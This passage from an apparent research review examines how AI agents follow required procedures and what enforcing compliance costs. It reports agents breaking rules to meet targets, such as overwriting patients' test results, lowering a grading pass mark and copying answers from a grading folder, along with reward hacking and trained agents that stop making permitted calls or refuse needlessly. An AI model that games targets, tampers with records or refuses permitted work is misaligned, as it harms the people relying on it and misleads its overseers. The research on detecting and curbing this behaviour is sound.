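$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences sum to 10 for accuracy and 40 for compliance, which gives correlations with size of 0.82 and 0.29. If size were unrelated to either score, a correlation at least as strong as 0.82 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.29 more than half the time.

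With only seven models, the true correlation between size and compliance could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.85, so the results do not show that size matters for accuracy but not for compliance. The models also come from four developers with different training methods, so even a strong correlation would not isolate the effect of size.

The model sizes are uncertain. DeepSeek (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro and 285 billion for V4-Flash, about twice the listed figures. Using these sizes changes the correlations slightly, to 0.86 for accuracy and 0.21 for compliance. Many of these models also use only a small part of their parameters for each token, such as 49 billion in V4-Pro and 3 billion in Qwen3-Next-80B. Ranking six of the models by parameters used per token (leaving out Kimi, and assuming that Gemma-4-31B uses all its parameters) gives correlations of 0.66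 for accuracy and 0.03 for compliance.

Comparing models from the same developer and generation removes some of the differences in training. In both such pairs, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4, the larger model complied more and gave more correct answers. Its higher compliance may therefore be due to greater capability, whatever the source.

### Steps out of order and steps left out

Most failures were in the order of the calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely followed the whole sequence in order, but it passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls and 96% of those on exact arguments.

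One reason, according to Elkoussy and Perez, is that models send several calls in one step when the procedure requires them one after another. The scoring counts this as an order failure, though it may be harmless, or even efficient, when the calls don't depend on each other. But it would defeat the purpose of Compiler-R1's test, which has to come before the search.

The number of calls better indicates whether an agent skipped steps, although an agent can also fail this check by making too many calls. The rank correlation between the number of calls and listed model size is 0.43, which is still weak evidence of a relationship with seven models.

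Missing steps were far more common in *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark in which six models had to follow procedural manuals. Of the failed checks, 76% involved a call that the agent never made. Agents may have missed more steps because they had to work out from the manual which ones applied.

Compliance typically varied by less than five percentage points across difficulty levels, for both large and small models. Gemma-4-26B's share of correct answers, however, fell from 38.9% at the easiest level to 25.0% at the hardest. The stable compliance is only weak evidence against the idea that smaller models lose track of procedures as they get longer, because a model can follow the same share of rules while fewer of its runs are free of violations.

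### Right answers without evidence

The made-up arithmetic gave models nothing to remember. In the code repository test by Elkoussy and Perez, by contrast, a model could answer from memory instead of reading the files. These are the results with the ordinary prompt, where "supported" answers are those that passed the grounding rule:

| Model | Right, supported | Right, unsupported | Wrong, supported | Wrong, unsupported |
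|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |

"Supported" here means only that the agent had seen what its answer mentioned. The two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their correct answers were fully supported. The 9B model supported about half of its answers, but 93% of those supported answers were wrong. Typically, it opened a file and named that file in its answer, although the function was elsewhere.

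The researchers suggest that models rely on memory when the procedure takes more effort to follow. As evidence, they cite a drop in correct answers from 52.0% to 24.0% as repositories become less popular, presumably because models saw less of that code in training. However, their appendix reverses these figures, giving 52.0% for the least popular repositories and 24.0% for the most popular. This counts against the memory explanation, but not decisively. The researchers acknowledge that popularity is confounded with repository size and complexity, and a famous library may be harder to search.

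Another reason for doubt is that the rule for counting answers as unsupported probably rejected many of them for reasons other than a lack of reading. Under the stricter prompt, which asked for a refusal when evidence was missing, Qwen3.5-397B opened about seven more files per run and its share of correct answers rose by 10 percentage points. Yet almost all of its correct answers still counted as unsupported.

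Smaller models can guess from memory too. When asked about a function in the plotting library matplotlib, the 9B model listed three directories, opened no files and named the library's main file. The function was in a different part of the repository.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

A larger model might also skip a check because it sees what it could gain. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested this with 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule helps an agent meet a performance target. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The agent could miss the target or, as one model did, overwrite the other patients' test results.

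The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, runs each scenario with two prompts, one demanding that the agent meet the target and the other only encouraging it. A panel of language models scores each run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a violation. heise online's *Goal or Rules* reported violation rates of 1.3% to 71.4% for the twelve models in an earlier version of the benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, one of the most powerful reasoning models at the time, had the highest rate. The current version covers twelve newer models, with rates ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

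Stronger models did not reliably commit fewer violations. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20. The newer version had a lower rate in five of nine model families and a higher rate in four, but only the increases for GPT and Grok were too large to attribute to chance.

A low violation rate can also reflect weak ability. Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 16.2%, but its average severity score was 1.68, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5. The published averages imply that Llama's runs without a violation scored at least 1.0 on average, and GPT-5.5's less than 0.1. A score of 2 covers carelessness, including failing to double-check a vague safety rule. The violation rate therefore leaves out many checks that a weaker model might miss by mistake.

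Li and colleagues also compared two sizes within each of two families, with 80 runs per model:

| Family | Violations, smaller model | Violations, larger model | Runs that got worse | Runs that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B and Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 | 13 |

If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would arise by chance about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 1 about 0.2% of the time. These figures treat the two runs of each scenario as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The improvement in Qwen3.6 is therefore much clearer than the decline in gpt-oss, but it may not be due to size. The researchers assumed that training was the same within each family, but Max-Preview is proprietary and may have had different safety training.

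Individual runs show how greater capability could help or hurt. In a school assessment scenario, the target was a pass rate of at least 85%. The 20B gpt-oss model ran the grading script, got 71% and stopped. The 120B model read the script, found that it could change the pass mark and lowered it until every student passed. In a hospital scenario, the smaller Qwen model left out an abdominal scan to stay within a cost target. The larger one included the scan because the patient might need urgent surgery, and missed the target.

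The larger models were also better at recognising their own violations. When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs, the 120B gpt-oss model identified 90% of its violations as unethical, compared with 61% for the 20B model. The larger Qwen3.6 model identified 96%, and the smaller one 71%. Models can therefore commit violations that they later recognise as unethical.

### Several sizes from one family

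In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) offer better evidence that small models lose track. They asked five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The models sometimes received a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now locked. They had to work this out from earlier messages or look it up. They gained nothing by trying to move a locked file, so a violation was probably a mistake and not a shortcut.

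Larger models made fewer of these mistakes. The violation rate fell gradually with size when the models acted without reasoning first, and sharply between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when they reasoned before each command. Reasoning lowered the rate at every size. For the 8B model, it cut the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule from 22.8% to about 2.3%. The 8B model looked up a file's status about three times per run without reasoning and about 1.6 times with it, so too few lookups do not explain its higher violation rate without reasoning.

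These results come from finished models, and the developer may not have trained all five sizes the same way. A few studies have applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to several sizes, but they measured reward hacking, not protocol compliance.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on programming problems. The models could pass the tests that set the reward without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. The larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. By the end of training, about 65% of the 14B model's solutions passed these tests but failed the real ones. This fits the expectation that larger models find more shortcuts.

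Two other studies found no such increase. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical tasks, using a weak model as the grader. The share of newly earned credit that stronger judges rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes, although the larger models had fewer training steps. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking became less common as models grew, but the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model was still 11.9% even with an improved reward.

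In these studies, the effect of model size seems to depend on the task and the reward. To measure how size affects skipped checks, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, several times each, starting from similar rates of compliance. They would also need to count skipped checks separately from other protocol violations.

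## What it costs to make an agent follow the protocol

A developer can train an agent to make its required checks, or add software that blocks a tool call if the agent has skipped a check. Either way, the agent may complete fewer tasks, refuse work it should have done, or use more computation. The size of these drawbacks varies across experiments, and in several the agent succeeded more often.

### Penalising violations in training

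Li and Shi tested agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that did not affect the outcome. For example, an agent had to check a precondition before acting and could not repeat a request that the other side had just refused. Agents trained only on results learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run.

An alternative method keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks each action. Training makes an action's tokens less likely if the action breaks a rule and more likely if it completes a required step. The agent also sees a few scripted demonstrations of compliant runs. Close to 100% of runs were then free of violations, and the success rate stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not complied by doing less.

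A more realistic test used TerminalBench, where the agent runs real commands in a closed-off computer environment and the penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a whole folder. These are averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Tasks solved | Violations per run | Productive actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 12.2% | 3.71 | About 4 |
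| Outcome reward and penalty | 9.7% | 0.66 | About 13 |

The fall in violations is large and clear, but the effect on success is uncertain. The model solves only about one task in ten, and the margin of error on the difference in success rates is nearly as large, at about 10 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that compliance reduced success.

The penalty also has to be paired with an incentive to act. When Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only a penalty for faulty steps, its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs. An agent can avoid this penalty by attempting nothing, a problem Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

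On τ-bench's airline tasks, general rules such as confirming before every call similarly taught the agent to avoid risky calls altogether, even with an outcome reward. Rules taken from the airline's own policy prevented this, but training with them did no better on average than training on outcomes alone. In one comparison, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcomes alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with rules about which changes the policy permits. Li and Shi argue that the remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and rules about what is permitted cannot help with that.

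In another test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write had no effect but still returned a success message. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule, and its success rate stayed at zero under every training method that used only rewards. A single scripted demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the procedure and apply it to new tasks. A missing check can therefore take little work to restore, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

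The rules take more work, because somebody has to write them as code. Li and Shi tried to avoid this by having the model judge its own runs. The model caught every violation that the rule program caught, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Training on its judgments still failed, resulting in 0.94 violations per run, compared with 0.38 when training used the program. Li and Shi attribute this to the false reports. However, the program's results are less reliable than they seem. Its success rate was 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what three training runs would give if one succeeded completely and two failed.

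### When the steps produce the answer

Compliance and accuracy both rose when Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on procedures like those in their benchmark. The training set had only 300 examples. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the answer, and a quarter from how closely the trace matched a correct reference trace.

| Test | Compliance | Correct answers | Tool calls per run |
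|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names (39 tasks) | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Procedures left out of training (39 tasks) | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |

The model improved on new tool names and new procedures, which suggests that it learned more than a few fixed sequences. Training took about 317 hours on one machine. On the full benchmark, the trained model made less than a fifth as many tool calls as the original model, because the original kept calling tools without making progress.

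These arithmetic tasks are the most favourable case for compliance, because an agent that skips a step will usually get the answer wrong. We can therefore learn little from the result about rules that don't affect the outcome. Elkoussy and Perez also did not train a comparison model on correct answers alone, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from rewarding compliance. One procedure, with branches inside nested loops, remained at 0% correct.

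### Learning to avoid the action altogether

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, October 2026) reported a less encouraging result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the text that a tool returns may contain an attacker's instructions, such as an order to send money to a stranger. A program checks every tool call against a written policy. The banking rules, for example, forbid transfers to anyone who is neither named by the user nor listed in the account's history.

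Such checkers normally only block calls, but Yu also used the checker's verdicts for training. The model attempted each training task several times, and Yu fine-tuned it on the runs that succeeded without a violation. Yu then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two outputs. The favoured output was a successful run with no violation, and the other was a run on the same task that made a forbidden call, cut off just after that call.

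| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 39.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 48.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 38.0% | 10.2% |

These figures are for new tasks under attack, with the checker switched off. Most of the useful information in the rejected runs came from their violations. When Yu repeated the 8B training using rejected runs that had failed without a violation, 31.9% of the resulting model's runs still contained a violation.

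The number of tasks the smaller model completed fell by more than a fifth. The larger model completed more tasks overall, but its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7% in the one training run with separate results.

Yu tested whether the models had learned the rule or had just become less likely to make calls in general. The test took 41 points from training runs and compared a permitted and a forbidden version of the next action at each. After training, neither model made the forbidden call in any of the 41 cases, whereas before training the 8B model made it in 56.1% of them and the 4B model in 19.5%. With only 41 cases, the true rate after training could still be as high as about 7%. Both models made the permitted call slightly more often than before. On their own, these results suggest that the models learned to distinguish permitted calls from forbidden ones.

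However, the 8B model's permitted calls were all payments or emails. In these cases, it never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, whether or not the policy allowed it. On new tasks, its permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and its permitted calendar entries on travel tasks fell from 16.7 to zero. Every travel task in the test that required a change needed a calendar entry, so the model went from completing 64.3% of those runs to completing none.

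One cause was that the training data contained no approved transfers, because the checker had wrongly refused the only legitimate ones in the successful banking runs. But the data did contain 25 approved calendar entries, and the model stopped creating those too. Yu concludes that training on both approved and rejected examples is necessary but not sufficient. Limiting the number of rejected examples for each tool raised overall completion to 43.9% but did not restore completion of the travel tasks.

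In a more extreme case, on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the agent made no changes to the database in any of 60 conversations after preference training. It therefore broke no rules about changes, yet it still passed 31.7% of the time, down from 40.0% before that training. Some tasks evidently require the agent to leave the database unchanged, so a score that combines them with the other tasks can make an agent that never changes anything look moderately competent.

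### How the reward combines result and procedure

Whether a trained agent bypasses a check depends partly on how the reward adds up. Elkoussy and Perez used a simple sum,

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,R_{answer} + 0.25\,e^{-d},$$

where $C$ is the compliance score and $d$ is the number of changes needed to turn the agent's trace into the reference trace. Suppose that skipping one check lowers $C$ by 0.025, which costs 0.0125 of reward. A correct answer earns 0.225 more than a wrong one in the right format. If the reward had only these two parts, the bypass would pay as soon as it raised the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points.

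With the last term, one missing call makes $d$ equal to 1 and lowers the reward by a further 0.158, so the bypass would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by about 76 percentage points to be worthwhile. But the penalty for each further omission shrinks quickly. Once an agent's trace differs from the reference in five places, one more omission lowers the reward by only about 0.001 through this term. The method also needs a reference trace, which is not usually available for a customer service call.

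Multiplication makes it harder to trade one fault against another success. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for financial advisers with the reward

$$R = R_{format} + S_{name} S_{coverage} S_{accuracy} + R_{efficiency} + R_{compliance}.$$

$S_{name}$ is 0 if the agent invents a tool, $S_{coverage}$ is the share of required tools it called, and $S_{accuracy}$ measures whether it gave them the right values. Liu multiplied the three scores, so perfect values cannot make up for an invented tool. When Liu added them instead, tool errors rose from 15% to 22% and task completion fell from 88% to 80%.

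Skipping an identity check would lower this product, but not to zero. If the task requires three tools and the agent calls the other two correctly, it still earns two thirds of the points. To keep the agent from trading the check for gains elsewhere, the developer would have to make the check a separate factor that is zero when the agent skips it.

$R_{compliance}$ is −10 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The other reward terms add up to at most 3, so an otherwise perfect run with a violation scores −7, below any run without one. A penalty of 5 was too small, and a penalty of 20 worked no better than 10. Without the penalty, tool errors were at 15% and task completion was at 87%, about the same as with it, so the penalty did not measurably reduce task completion in this system.

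The rules restrict wording, such as never guaranteeing a return on an investment, and do not require the agent to take steps in a certain order. The system's best-known result is a fall in violations from 12% to 0.8%, compared with an older product that chained several models together. Liu credits the improvement mainly to a later DPO stage based on compliance officers' judgements. That stage at first made the model refuse 8% of requests unnecessarily, but adding about 300 examples that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one reduced this to 1.5%.

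Under GRPO, a very large penalty for a violation obscures most of what the group could have taught the model about doing the task well, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. Suppose four runs score −7, 2, 2.5 and 3, and only the first violated the protocol. Their advantages are about −1.73, +0.45, +0.58 and +0.70, so training reinforces the weakest compliant run almost two thirds as strongly as the best one. Without the violating run, the other three would get −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This matters less once violations become rare, and in Liu's training they fell below 3% of runs after 1,000 steps.

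The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a different approach, which leaves the reward alone and adjusts the credit for individual steps. If a run has advantage $A$, step $k$ receives

$$\tilde{A}_k = \begin{cases} w_k A & \text{if } A > 0,\\ A & \text{if } A \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where the weight $w_k$ lies between −1 and 1. A sound step has a weight of 1, and a faulty one has a lower weight that can cancel its credit or turn it into a penalty. In the earlier example of four order changes, the run that skipped the identity check had an advantage of +0.58. A weight of −1 on the order change would give that step −0.58 and leave the rest of the run at +0.58. This deals neatly with the problem that an outcome reward praises every step of a successful run.

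The weights do not help when all the runs succeed, because every advantage is then zero. A separate penalty for violations, like Li and Shi's, would still distinguish runs that broke the protocol from runs that followed it. The faults that *Intern-S2-Preview* lists are mostly technical, such as malformed or repeated calls, so a developer who wanted to stop the agent from skipping an identity check would have to add that rule. The published reward curves cover the whole training method and do not isolate the effect of the weights.

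### Blocking a call before it runs

Training makes violations less likely, but software outside the model can prevent them if it can recognise them while the agent is still working. For example, it can enforce "No search before a test" by stopping the search, but it can't enforce "Confirm the cancellation afterwards", because an omission is certain only when the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of blocking calls in their benchmark. Under "block-and-warn", the software stops the call and explains the problem, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", repeating the call does not override the block, and the run ends after repeated violations of the same rule.

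| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The milder setting worked better. It raised average compliance from 0.76 to 0.85 and accuracy by about two percentage points, while soft-block left average compliance slightly lower than no blocking at all. Ending a run early prevents the agent from completing the remaining steps, and the score counts those as violations too. (The paper's text calls soft-block the worst setting for four of the seven models, but its own figures show three.)

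A company may see smaller gains than these. The software took its rules from a correct reference trace, so its warnings could hint at the right next step. In a real system, stopping an agent halfway can also do harm. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one, the customer is left without a flight.

### Checks that raised the success rate

Blocking a forbidden action can improve results when the action would have spoiled them. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Some of these failures may not have been violations, since an agent that books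 the wrong flight or forgets a change also leaves a wrong database without an error.

The researchers wrote four small programs, called gates, to inspect a proposed change before the tool carried it out. One checked whether the policy allowed a cancellation, and another checked whether a baggage charge was correct. The other two stopped the agent from changing the number of passengers or editing a record it had not read. A gate reads the database and makes no model calls, so it takes almost no compute to run.

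| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 attempts per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 further attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 attempts per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The agent also became more consistent. GPT-4o mini succeeded on all five attempts at 8% of tasks without gates and 26% with them. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no gain to about 21 points.

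Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 calls in the audit, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Writing a gate takes little effort, but somebody has to check its decisions against real cases before trusting it.

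Gates could add little on the retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. The success rate on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked the agent's corrected requests.

The airline result might not be as good elsewhere. The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they had written them for. Agents also received an explanation when they were blocked, which may have helped them as much as the block itself. The researchers did not try stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt, but that probably would not have worked for some tasks, because the agent believed a customer who lied about the facts, while the gate looked up the booking.

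### When the agent cannot recover

After the gate blocks an action, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini failed all five attempts because it kept getting the same refusal.

Sah and colleagues found this to be the normal outcome with two small open models on τ-bench. They compared an ordinary agent with versions that planned each action and had a verifier review it. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, which included the policy in the strictest version. The agent had up to three attempts to produce an action the verifier would accept.

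When at least one of its actions was blocked, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of tasks in the easier settings and almost none in the hardest retail settings. In most settings, fewer than 5% of runs both succeeded and obeyed the policy. The extra planning and checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which the researchers call the verifier tax.

These recovery rates do not measure how much the verifier lowered the success rate. The verifier probably blocks agents more often on difficult tasks, many of which they would have failed anyway, and the count of interventions includes ordinary tool errors. A better measure would compare success rates on the same tasks with and without the verifier.

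The verifier also couldn't always stop a violation, because the software carried out the third attempt even if the verifier had rejected all three. Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted violations at a rate of up to 94%, but they describe this rate as a share of forbidden actions in one place and as a share of runs in another. If it is the share of runs with at least one rejection, it doesn't measure how many violations the verifier stopped.

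### Removing the shortcut

Developers can sometimes remove the shortcut by changing the environment. Thaman did this in the Reward Hacking Benchmark with measures such as restricting which files the agent could read. These measures cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points without reducing task success. That is a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%.

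In one example, the agent had to find certain request identifiers in a large service log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task properly. It was already capable of this, so without the shortcut it only had to do some extra work.

The locked account tools in *VAmoS Part Deux* do the same for an identity check. Developers can build such locks only for shortcuts somebody has already thought of.

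### Why some studies find a trade-off and others do not

Much of the disagreement comes from what the original success rate included. Suppose an agent has $S_c$ clean successes, $S_v$ corrupt successes and $F_v$ failed runs with a violation. A gate then blocks every violation, and the agent recovers and completes the task in a share $r$ of the blocked runs. The gate also makes some mistakes, which cost the agent a share $e$ of its clean successes. The number of successes changes by

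$$r F_v - (1-r) S_v - e S_c.$$

The first term is the gain from runs that the violation would have caused to fail. The second is the loss of corrupt successes that the agent cannot achieve again while following the rules, and the last is the damage from mistaken blocks.

The two agents from the earlier comparison of scores, each with 100 runs, respond very differently to the same gate. Suppose that the gate makes no mistakes and that both agents recover 20% of the time:

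| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes before | 45 | 60 |
| Corrupt successes before | 35 | 5 |
| Failures with a violation before | 15 | 33 |
| All successes, before and after | 80 → 55 | 65 → 67.6 |
| Clean successes, before and after | 45 → 55 | 60 → 67.6 |

Both agents produced more acceptable work with the gate than without it. Judged by total success alone, the gate appears to have badly hurt agent A and slightly helped agent B, but agent A's apparent loss consists entirely of runs that should not have counted.

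The airline gates worked in conditions like agent B's. Because the score depends on the final database, a forbidden change usually makes the agent fail the task anyway. When Yu checked successful airline runs against rules about such changes, 95% to 99% of those in the training sets broke none, although in another set, run without a gate, 17 of 98 successes broke a rule. When so few successes break a rule, an accurate gate can hardly lower the score. A gate that enforces a rule with no effect on the final database, such as an identity check, could lower it more.

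Recovery matters just as much. If agent A recovered from 80% of blocks instead of 20%, its total would rise from 80 to 85. Recovery depends on the model, on how clearly the software explains the refusal, and on whether the task has a permitted solution at all. When a caller cannot prove who they are, the agent should leave the account unchanged, and a benchmark should not count that as lost success.

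Recovery also depends on the purpose of the protocol. In the arithmetic procedures, the required steps supplied numbers that the agent needed, so returning to the procedure also brought the agent closer to the answer. An identity check provides protection but does not help the agent complete the request, so some loss of speed or completed requests will remain even with better training methods.

Training can make an agent avoid permitted actions, just as an inaccurate gate can block them. An agent that stops creating calendar entries because some were forbidden loses clean successes on tasks that need the permitted ones. This failure is harder to see than a mistaken block, because logs don't include actions the agent never attempted. A developer can find it only by testing tasks that require the permitted version of each restricted action.

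A developer can estimate most of a gate's effect on performance before enforcing it by having the gate log the actions it would block. The log shows how many successes were corrupt, how many failures involved a violation, and how often the gate would have stopped a legitimate action. Only the recovery rate has to be measured in a trial where the gate blocks actions.
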